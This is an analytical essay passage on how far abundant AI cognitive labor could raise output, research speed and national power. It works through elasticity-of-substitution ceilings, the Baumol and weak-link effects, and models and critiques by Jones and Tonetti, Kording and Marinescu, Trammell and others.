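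His timetable for medicine has moved much less. In the 2024 essay, he allowed 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives to defeat most diseases. In the September 2026 essay, he says AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. This fits his original view that AI can get smarter quickly without speeding up the biological processes in cells and patients.

Even the faster progress in AI depends on physical inputs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to a system that designs its own successor "given enough compute". In a passage quoted in Forward Future's *The bottleneck migrates*, the company adds that the supply chain, including the pace of chip fabrication, could turn out to be the main constraint on AI progress. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has a close view of the speed-up he describes but also a commercial interest in how powerful AI seems, though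 here he uses his account to argue for slowing down.

### What would separate the three views

Recent events fit all three views fairly well. Smith reports that AI has disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while slightly more people work in long-distance trucking than a decade ago. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and other mathematicians can check a proof soon after it appears. Even the most optimistic writers expect physical work to change later. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against their view, though ordinary growth after ten years of abundant AI labor would be much stronger evidence.

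Biology offers a better test. If millions of AI researchers worked on biology and major new techniques still appeared about once a year, the limit would probably be experiments or data. Amodei expects ten or more a year, with treatments arriving more slowly because clinical trials take time. Those who expect the most from additional thinking would predict that trials also soon become much shorter, as simulations and new methods replace long waits.

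Results in forecasting and strategy would test Barak and Edelman's view more directly. They would expect AI's lead over well-equipped human teams to shrink as the questions reach further into the future, and little difference between companies run by AI and companies run by people with equally good AI engineers. If the AI-run companies kept pulling ahead for a decade, planning would be far more valuable than Barak and Edelman think. Election forecasts would help test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about irreducible error, but only over many elections, since anyone can call a few correctly by luck.

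For physical production, the most useful facts would be how long it takes to build a large factory and how much that time falls from one generation of AI to the next. If construction still took more than two years despite far better designs and schedules, materials and physical labor would be the limit. A fall to a few months would support the writers who expect thinkers to obtain whatever they lack, especially if robots had done most of the work. On Amodei's view, construction time should hardly change at first and then fall as builders adopt new methods, though he does not say how soon.

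## How far thought can replace machines, materials and hands

Much of the disagreement about what thinking can achieve is about the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive labor and physical inputs. If σ is below one, a fixed stock of factories caps output, but the cap may be barely above current output or many times higher, depending on the exact value of σ. The estimates economists usually cite are for capital and labor, a different pair of inputs, so both sides have to argue from those and from the history of automation.

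### The ceiling

The standard formula for combining two inputs is

Y = [a·T^ρ + (1−a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Y is output, T is the amount of thought, P is the amount of physical input, and a is the weight on thought, between 0 and 1. If T and P both start at 1, which keeps the numbers simple, output also starts at 1 and a is the initial share of income that goes to thinkers.

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks toward zero as T grows. If P stays at 1, output can therefore never exceed (1−a)^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. For example, when σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and T^ρ is 1/T. If thought initially earns half of all income, the limit is twice the starting output; ten times as much thought raises output to 1.82 times its starting level, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98 times.

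| σ | Output with 100 times as much thought | Output with unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.3, a country with unlimited thought produces no more than an ordinary rival with 35 percent more workers and factories. At σ = 0.8, the rival would need 16 times as many of both to match it. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about power if their estimates of σ differ by a few tenths.

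The ceiling is less informative when σ is close to one, because output approaches it slowly. As σ rises from 0.8 to 1, the ceiling rises from 16 to infinity, but the gain from a hundredfold increase in thought only about doubles. The ceiling also depends on thinkers' starting share of income. At σ = 0.8, it is 16 if they start with half of income and about 5 if they start with a third.

### The Baumol effect

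In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet still took four players half an hour to perform, as it had in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produced many times more than his great-grandfather had. Musicians' pay had to keep up with factory pay, so concerts became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The Baumol effect is the tendency of slowly improving activities to take a growing share of spending as fast-improving ones become cheaper.

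Suppose a nursing service needs one hour of computing and one hour of care for each patient, and each hour costs $10. Computing is then half of the $20 bill, and halving its price cuts the bill by a quarter. Once computing costs 10 cents an hour, it is only 1 percent of a $10.10 bill, and halving its price again saves about half a percent. The service could use its savings to take more patients, but each would need another hour of care, and there are no more carers than before. Even if computing keeps improving as fast as ever, the service gains almost nothing more from it.

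In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI. They suggested that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Economists can use this effect to learn about σ from income shares. An input that becomes abundant earns a falling share of income when σ is below one, a constant share when σ is exactly one, and a rising share when σ is above one. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research appeared earlier) and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, examines the obvious test case, computing. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of income that American businesses paid for the use of computers was only about 3.7 percent in the late 1990s, rose to 4.3 percent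 in the dot-com boom, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

Jones and Tonetti take the fall in computing's share as a sign that σ is below one, but it is much weaker evidence of how far below. Suppose computing power grew a thousandfold relative to everything else while its share fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computers had done the same jobs throughout, the formula would give a σ of about 0.95. With a σ of 0.3, the share would have fallen almost to zero. A σ of 0.3 is believable only because computers kept taking over new jobs, such as navigation and bookkeeping, which gave businesses new reasons to pay for them.

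AI may also be departing from this pattern for now. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while the quality-adjusted output of AI grew much faster. An input whose share of income grows as it becomes abundant appears to have σ above one. But the share of computers also rose in the late 1990s before it fell, and some current AI spending is a bet on future customers.

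### Estimates for capital and labor

Economists have often estimated σ between capital (machines, buildings and software) and labor, and according to Jones and Tonetti, the estimates are almost always below one. Young (2025) finds about 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7. Gechert and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier estimates and examined how they were affected by method and by publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some kinds of result more readily than others. They argue for an average of 0.3.

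If these figures applied to thought and physical inputs, and each started with half of income, the ceiling on output would be between 1.35 and about 5 times its current level.

It isn't clear that estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labor apply to thought and physical inputs. Labor in these studies includes bricklayers as well as architects, and capital includes software as well as cranes. When a builder hires an excavator because diggers have become expensive, one physical input replaces another. When an insurer replaces clerks with software, a machine takes over some thinking. Both raise the measured elasticity, but neither is evidence of whether more architects could make up for a shortage of cranes. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, and nobody has seen one of the two inputs become a hundred times more plentiful.

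σ can also change as the economy changes. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that pay a large fixed cost to train an AI system and then a small cost each time they use it. In this model, the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI starts above one and falls below one as automation spreads. If thought and physical inputs behaved similarly, the first years of cheap thinking would seem to prove the optimists right, and the limit that physical inputs place on output would become visible only later. However, the model was fitted to computer vision, and it covers substitution between AI and workers rather than between AI and factories.

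### Weak links

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 "O-ring theory" of production after them. A weak link is a task that limits the whole because the other tasks cannot make up for it.

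Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also cites radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because machines would soon read the scans. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

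Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy as a set of tasks. Every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Within a single task, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when the firm switches from the worker to the machine. Machines can therefore replace people completely in one task after another while the tasks not yet automated limit total output. If machines became infinitely good at 95 percent of equally important tasks and people still did the rest, output would be only about 3.6 times as high.

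They choose 0.3 partly because estimates of σ between capital and labor are an upper limit on σ between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. The capital-labor estimates include both responses, but σ between tasks covers only the first.

In the model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this gap has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business since 1950. At that rate, a machine that costs the same as a worker today would cost about half as much as the worker in 20 years.

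### Automation since 1950

To measure how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when each task was automated, and no official statistics record that. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. For the car industry, they asked it for 100 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950, such as fitting windshields. They then asked it what fraction of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on. They did much the same for other industries and for private business as a whole.

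The estimated share of tasks in private business that were automated rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over just under 2 percent of people's remaining tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti then imagined that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving at their historical pace but only at the tasks they already did. The economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more workers and more capital do not explain) between 1950 and 2023. The reason is the Baumol effect. As machines improved, their tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, compared with an actual share of 42 percent in 2023, and further improvement would have added almost nothing to growth.

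This result is striking support for the view that progress comes from fixing weak links rather than from making strong links stronger, but it depends heavily on the inputs. The loss is 57 percent with σ at 0.1. With σ at 0.5 it is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. The dates from ChatGPT matter even more. If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving hardly any growth for the freeze to remove. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how consistent the answers are.

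They also mark the paper as preliminary, and its estimates have changed. The January 2026 version put the machines' advantage at 5 percentage points or more a year, and the March version at 3 or more across all the industries they studied. Balsinde, summarizing their February talk, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.

### Two simulations of the future

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. That raises output, which pays for more research. Weak links slow this loop, because the tasks that still need people limit both production and discovery.

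In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. The results look the same for the next 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do a few.

The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the date marks where the model stops being usable. The model leaves out land, energy and raw materials, and nothing in it limits growth once machines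 do all the work.

A rough formula shows why the two results differ so much. Jones and Tonetti add the yearly improvement in people to the automation rate divided by (1−σ), and divide the sum by the growth rate of total output. If the ratio is above one, growth explodes. For private business it is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1, and their exact calculation gives 0.95. For the computer industry, with an automation rate of 4 percent, it is about 2. The cautious simulation is therefore only just below the threshold. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the ratio for private business would be 1.3, and growth would eventually explode there too, though very slowly.

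In Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent in the fast case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of the work, puts that in 2040 and reports that the newer paper uses a σ of 0.2. Growth is therefore faster despite a stricter assumption about weak links, because other assumptions also changed.

For the question of power, it matters more that the fast simulation assumes excavators, ovens and delivery vans all improve as quickly as computers. A country that suddenly had an abundance of planners and engineers would first have to make those machines improve that quickly.

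### What the critics dispute

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it suits AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that a real firm held back by one task has every reason to aim its research at that task. A side with millions of spare engineers could put a thousand of them on each task that holds it back.

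Firms have had the same incentive to automate their costliest tasks since 1950, yet they automated only about 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year. This suggests that incentives alone are not enough. It doesn't refute Coey, because those firms never had a hundredfold increase in engineers.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third input, which investment could make grow much faster than the human workforce. This would remove the shortage of labor wherever the work is purely cognitive. It would not remove the shortage of kindergarten teachers or of electricians who work in old buildings, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that machines may not do for decades. Coey's suggestion that the model include tasks machines and people do together would help more with such jobs. When AI guides a novice electrician, for example, better machines make people more productive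 at the tasks that limit output. Coey offers no numbers for any of these changes and admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

Amodei's point that limits loosen over time is a more general reason to doubt a low σ. Owners who replace an old factory, for example, can choose a design that uses less steel or fewer workers. The task model includes part of this, since firms automate more tasks as machines improve, but it fixes σ between tasks at a low value.

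Time also lets people build more physical inputs, which raises the ceiling. In the formula, output with unlimited thought is a fixed multiple of P, so doubling P doubles the ceiling. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use nearly the same formula, with physical machines, including computers and robots, on one side and the combined thinking of people and AI on the other. They assume that σ is below one rather than estimating it. Under this assumption, machines become the bottleneck, and their owners receive a growing share of all income. That gives people a strong reason to build more machines, and in the long run output grows as fast as the stock of machines.

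A low σ is compatible with very fast growth if machines can multiply quickly. If robots built more robots, as discussed earlier, and a country's industry doubled every year, the country would have 32 times as much of everything after five years, even at σ = 0.3. Unlimited thought without new factories would have raised its output by 35 percent.

Bayesian Investor similarly argues, in discussing Jones and Tonetti, that once robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person, human labor will no longer be among the remaining weak links, so σ between human and automated tasks will stop mattering. The blog forecasts such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, with some limits, such as energy, remaining even then.

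If software is the main thing holding robots back, thought can replace hands almost directly, because a better program can make a clumsy arm useful and costs almost nothing to copy. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, however, robot software already learns about as well as people do and mostly needs more computing power and data, so ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. More engineers would help with that too, but somebody has to make and test each new part, and the shortage of precise gear units described earlier would still limit production. The blog also mentions recent experiments in which better software made up for crude hardware.

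Even a software problem can take a long time to solve. Charles Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Cars already had working engines, brakes and steering, so they mostly lacked the ability to see and decide. Far more engineers might have shortened the work, but developers spent some of that time collecting experience on real roads.

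### Weak links as targets

In a contest, a side can damage what its rival produces as well as produce more itself, and weak links favor the side with more thinkers when it attacks this way. Charles Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. His example is an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system or a laboratory that handles viruses.

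In the formula, with σ = 0.3 and thought and physical inputs each starting at half of income, unlimited thought raises a country's output by 35 percent, while losing half of its physical inputs cuts output by 38 percent. A side that could gain little by improving its own factories might therefore gain more by finding the few refineries, power stations or software systems its rival depends on, to attack them. The rival can protect itself with stockpiles and spare plants, but these are also physical inputs, and it has to build them before the attack.

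## How much output free cognitive labor would add

How much a country would gain from free cognitive labor depends on σ and on how much of its economy consists of cognitive labor. Economists often begin with Charles Hulten's rule, under which a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the size of the gain multiplied by the activity's share of spending. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it 10 percent more productive adds about 0.2 percent to output.

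The rule fails for large gains when σ is below one, because the Baumol effect shrinks software's 2 percent share as software becomes cheap. If the share stayed fixed, each doubling of software's productivity would add about 1.4 percent to output, without limit.

In his May 2026 slides, Charles Jones calculates that having infinite software today would make us just 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti get such figures from the ceiling described earlier, which for tasks with share s is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times current output. The 2 percent figure assumes σ = 0.5, because the exponent is then one and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), or 1.02 for software. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use in most of their work, the gain is 0.9 percent, and at 0.75 it is about 6 percent.

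The example also assumes that software does only the jobs it does now. A country with unlimited programmers would write programs for work that people still do, and Jones and Tonetti themselves attribute most past growth to machines taking over new tasks. So 2 percent may be a fair estimate of what perfecting today's software is worth, but free programming could be worth much more.

### How much of the economy is thinking

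To apply the formula to all cognitive labor, we need its share of output. Workers receive about two thirds of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely at a computer. That makes cognitive labor about a third of GDP.

The share would be higher if it were based on the 60 percent of workers who teleworked during the pandemic. If those workers earned 60 percent of all pay, their work would be 40 percent of GDP. They probably earned more than that, because desk jobs tend to pay better. But many of them normally worked in person and teleworked only because of the emergency. Teachers taught from home, for example, and Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that students did significantly worse in districts that relied on virtual learning.

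Kording and Marinescu also estimate how much work is physical. About 30 percent of American workers have jobs that require the use of their feet or legs, and 34 percent do no keyboard work. Manual occupations account for 44 percent of employment but only 30 percent of earnings. If all other work counted as cognitive, cognitive labor would make up about 47 percent of GDP. That is too high, because the other work includes surgeons and others who have to be present.

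The table shows how many times its present level output would reach with an unlimited supply of each kind of work.

| Work in unlimited supply | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of paid work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Pandemic telework | 40% | 1.24 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| All non-manual work | 47% | 1.31 | 1.9 | 6.6 |

Uncertainty about the cognitive share matters much less than uncertainty about σ. At σ = 0.3, going from the lowest estimate of the share for all cognitive work to the highest adds 12 percentage points to the output gain, whereas raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 nearly triples output even on the lowest estimate. Errors in the two can also cancel out. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles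 Jones's essay, reports a calculation in which cognitive labor makes up half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent when AI replaces all of it. The formula gives 19 percent for that share if σ is 0.2, and also for a share of one third if σ is 0.3.

These figures leave out the work that people replaced by AI could do in other jobs, which could matter a great deal in a contest. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so in effect the accountants and designers whom AI replaces do nothing. If cognitive labor made up a third of GDP and these people were as valuable in new jobs as in their old ones, the remaining tasks would have 50 percent more inputs, and total output would rise by 78 percent rather than 19. Retrained accountants would be less useful than that, especially if they had to share the existing machines, so the real gain would lie between the two figures.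 A country short of truck drivers and soldiers might therefore gain more from the people whom AI frees than from the extra cognitive labor.

### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

Kording and Marinescu include this movement of workers in their model. A physical sector combines machines with people, and an intelligence sector combines AI with people. The economy needs the output of both. Workers move to whichever sector pays more until wages are equal, while AI gradually takes over the tasks in the intelligence sector.

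Kording and Marinescu assume that AI and people replace each other fairly easily within that sector, and set the elasticity of substitution between intelligence tasks at 2.2. Between the two sectors they use an elasticity (σ) of 0.6, borrowed from estimates for capital and labor in American manufacturing. In *Intelligence saturation*, a plain-language account of the work, Kording says that everything depends on how well the two sectors' outputs can replace each other, and that nobody is measuring it.

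In the model, output rises throughout as AI takes over more intelligence tasks, while wages rise at first and then fall. AI makes physical workers more productive, as when a better diagnosis saves a nurse a wasted visit. But as more people move from desk jobs to physical ones, they have to share the same number of machines, and eventually this lowers wages more than the productivity gain raises them. Doubling the stock of physical machines makes wages rise more steeply and reach a higher peak.

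That pattern assumes a fixed amount of AI. If AI capital doubles every six months and takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. With slower growth in AI and a σ of 1.33, wages fall before AI has taken over all these tasks, but afterwards they grow without limit. High substitutability is bad for workers during the transition but good for output. The model measures wages in goods, so it already accounts for purchasing power, which one reader of Kording's post argued mattered more than wages because prices would fall too.

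With Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, unlimited AI would raise output to about 18 times its level in a world where people did all the intelligence work, a far higher ceiling than Jones and Tonetti's. Intelligence work earns about three quarters of all income in that starting world. That share and the higher σ together account for a factor of 8. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from more than 80 percent of the workforce moving into physical jobs.

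The ceiling depends most on the share of income that intelligence work earns at the start. Kording and Marinescu chose the weight that determines this share to illustrate the rise and fall in wages, and they don't present it as a measurement. If intelligence work earned a third of income instead, the factor of 8 would fall to 1.8. The ceiling also depends on the starting date. They suggest, as a rough approximation, that computers had taken over about 14 percent of intelligence work by 2018. If the model starts from that point, the ceiling is about 6 times the starting output.

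All of these ceilings assume a fixed number of machines. If software is the main thing holding robots back, neither the 19 percent ceiling nor the 18 times one would be very reliable.

### Forecasts for a decade and measurements at work

Forecasts for the next ten years are usually much lower, because they depend on how much work firms hand over to AI and how much they save by doing so. In one of two forecasts cited by Jones and Tonetti, the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity. In the other, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over a decade, AI would add less than 1 percent to productivity under the first forecast and about 7 percent under the second.

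Under Hulten's rule, output rises by 1 percent if AI cuts costs by 20 percent in a twentieth of all work. To reach the higher forecast of 7 percent, AI would have to cut costs by 20 percent in 35 percent of all work, or by 40 percent in 17.5 percent of it. Neither forecast is an estimate of what unlimited thinking could do. Yet 7 percent is more than a third of Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent, even though people often treat 0.7 points as an optimistic forecast and 19 percent as a pessimistic ceiling.

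Studies of generative AI at work find large productivity gains in particular tasks but small gains overall. Kording and Marinescu review studies in which it raised productivity by 15 to 56 percent in tasks such as writing and programming. But in Danish administrative data, workers who used chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time. In a national survey of American adults in August and November 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent across the whole workforce. Since workers receive two thirds of GDP, a 1.4 percent saving would raise output by about 0.9 percent under Hulten's rule, if people used the saved time to produce more.

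The gains shrink partly because AI speeds up only part of a job. If an analyst spends a fifth of her week writing reports and AI halves the time, she saves 10 percent of the week. If she uses that time to write more reports but her manager still reads only two a week, the extra reports lead to no more decisions, and the manager's attention becomes the next bottleneck. The firm could give the manager an AI system too, or let the analyst make more decisions herself, but either change takes longer than buying a chatbot.

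Kording and Marinescu consider the small overall gains consistent with intelligence saturation. They also cite a report that only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools, compared with 40 percent for general-purpose ones. But slow adoption would produce the same numbers, and firms that are slow to adopt AI would still gain later, whereas saturated firms would gain little even from better AI. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, and they date from a time when most workers used AI to answer questions or draft text rather than to complete whole projects.

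According to the studies Kording and Marinescu cite, information and communication technology added no more than 1 percentage point a year to growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. That is small compared with the improvement in chips, but ten times Acemoglu's forecast for AI. American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. Charles Jones suggests in his slides that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI could add a good deal to output without raising the growth rate.

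### GDP as a measure of power

All these estimates use real GDP, the value of what a country produces after adjusting for changes in prices. Its growth rate is the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by spending on each. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that this makes real GDP a poor guide to which of two possible futures would leave people better off.

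He imagines an economy that produces only food and grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more and more of their income on music, so GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1. Everyone has as much food as before and can hear music too, but the economy appears to have slowed. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further. People would then have the same amount of food as in a world that never invented music, but a lower measured GDP.

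Trammell accepts that GDP works well for comparing countries in the same year, or one country across decades. He expects it to work badly after full automation, because robots could make far more of everything people buy today while spending moved to new things that were still scarce. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds GDP down before growth exceeds ten times its current rate. Including other causes, he puts the chance that growth never gets that high at about one in two.

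Many of the things that might limit GDP in these futures, such as a shortage of beaches, would do little to limit a country's military power. Suppose weapons make up 5 percent of a country's output, and new designs allow the same factories and workers to make ten times as many. Its enemy then faces ten times as many weapons, but at σ = 0.5 the substitution formula gives a rise in total output of less than 5 percent, because the country has no more housing, food or child care than before.

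GDP can also overstate power, since it includes much that is of no use in a war. A government can move some cooks and hairdressers into arms factories, but that takes time, and the factories need machines. War production also has its own bottlenecks, such as fuel and trained crews. To estimate how much free cognitive labor would add to a country's power, we would need σ for the things a war uses up, which the economy-wide estimates don't provide.

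For some purposes, Trammell would replace GDP with energy consumption, which he suggests as an index of how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources. Energy consumption also has some appeal as a measure of economic and military power, because smelting, chipmaking and transport need a lot of energy, while beaches and string quartets need very little. But it would miss much of what good planning achieves. For example, an army that organised its deliveries better would burn less fuel and so look weaker by this measure.

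## Research, experiments and the building of the atomic bomb

A country with free cognitive labor could make today's goods with less effort, and it could also invent weapons, drugs and machines that its rivals lack. A new weapon may matter more in a war than a few percent of extra output. But inventing things takes experiments, materials and sometimes whole new industries, so research, like production, has weak links.

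### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones, whose model made Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence" measurable, treats a research project as a list of tasks. To design a cancer drug, for example, a team has to find a harmful mutation, work out how the affected protein behaves, look for a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Researchers do some tasks and machines do the rest, including microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress.

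The benefit of better machines depends on θ (theta), which sets how strongly the weakest tasks limit the whole project. If θ is 1, progress follows the ordinary average of what the tasks achieve, so strong results on one task can make up for weak results on another. If θ is −1, progress follows the harmonic average, which stays close to the lowest values. Suppose two equally important tasks both start at a level of 1, and one of them improves a millionfold. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic average rises only to about 2. θ determines the elasticity of substitution through the formula σ = 1/(1−θ), so a θ of −1 means a σ of 0.5.

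Researchers' pay makes up about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so Jones usually starts with machines at one third of spending. If θ is −1 and the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research speeds up 2.25 times. The substitution formula for whole economies gives a ceiling of only 1.5 for the same share and σ. The research figure is higher because infinitely good machines cost almost nothing to use, so the laboratory can move their third of the budget to the remaining tasks. Those tasks then have 1.5 times as much money as before, which raises the speedup from 1.5 to 2.25.

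This assumes that the laboratory can hire 50 percent more researchers at the going wage. A single laboratory probably can, but a country racing against a rival may already employ all its experienced physicists, in which case its ceiling would be closer to 1.5.

The 2.25-fold speedup is also too high for AI alone, because much of laboratories' non-salary spending goes to buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, improving it infinitely affects a sixth of the budget and speeds up research 1.44 times. In the model, progress is proportional to spending, so a rival without this AI could keep up by spending 44 percent more on research.

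Much larger gains are possible when machines also take over tasks that people do now. The table shows how many times faster research becomes if θ = −1 and machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | Machines 100 times better | Infinitely good machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| A quarter | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
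| Half | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 1.8 | 20 | 36 |
| Nine tenths | 2.0 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 225 | no ceiling |

Jones sets a tenfold speed-up as the mark of "transformative" AI, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth roughly ten- to twentyfold. Machines can't reach that mark, however intelligent they are, unless they take over about half of the tasks that people now do. If they take over 60 percent, they have to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80 percent they only have to become ten times as productive. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would therefore miss the tenfold mark if more than half of researchers' work had to happen away from a computer.

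Smaller gains could still decide a contest. If two countries start level and one does research 1.44 times as fast for ten years, it finishes with 4.4 years' more progress than its rival. This assumes that its discoveries don't leak and that progress stays equally hard. Jones cites evidence that progress in computer chips and the wider economy gets harder as it advances, so he expects a jump in AI to speed up research more at first than later.

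### How strong the bottlenecks are

The ceiling of 2.25 depends heavily on θ. With machines at a third of spending, the ceiling would be 1.8 if θ were −2 and 3.4 if θ were −0.5. If θ were zero, there would be no ceiling.

Jones bases his choice of −1 mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, using differences among the people on research teams. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. This is good evidence that a strong colleague can't fully make up for a weak one. It is less direct evidence about AI, because the study looked at differences among people, not machines, and no team had a member a thousand times better than the others.

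Like Charles Jones, Benjamin Jones points to matrix inversion, which computers have made vastly faster without giving economists a vastly better understanding of the economy. He takes this as a strong sign that θ is low. But the example supports that conclusion only if inverting matrices was a large part of economists' work. If it was 1 percent, a billionfold improvement would speed up economics by only about 23 percent even at a θ of zero, so we can't infer from slow progress in economics whether θ is zero or −1.

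Particle physics is a better example, because computing took over central tasks in the field. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who wrote a commentary on the paper, observes that people still do a large share of the important work there. New instruments create new jobs for people, such as deciding what to look for in far more data. If AI does too, the share of tasks left to people may fall more slowly than one would expect from the list of tasks AI can do.

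The model also takes the list of tasks as given. If a simulation replaced some drug trials, Jones could count this as a machine taking over a task, but his formulas don't include how much thought building the simulation would take, or how many trials its builders would need for data.

### Mathematics and laboratories

Jones expects a superintelligent system to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, but he thinks the speedup may be only modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

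Results so far fit this contrast. In mid-2025 AI systems could solve very few of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics, and by September 2026 the best could solve nearly all of them. In a randomized trial of novices working in a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to the main outcome.

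These results measure different things, however. The mathematics problems tested what AI could do alone on questions that somebody had already posed. The trial tested whether AI could help beginners with manual work, and it used models that are now more than a year old. An experienced biologist might gain much more from AI, mainly by choosing better experiments. Still, the trial is a warning that an AI that can answer questions about a procedure may not be able to get a novice to carry it out.

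Most technologies draw on several fields, so slow progress in some fields can hold back even a side that leads in the faster ones. Jones describes a similar problem for the economy as a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks delay research in each field and slow fields then limit overall growth.

### Computing power in AI research

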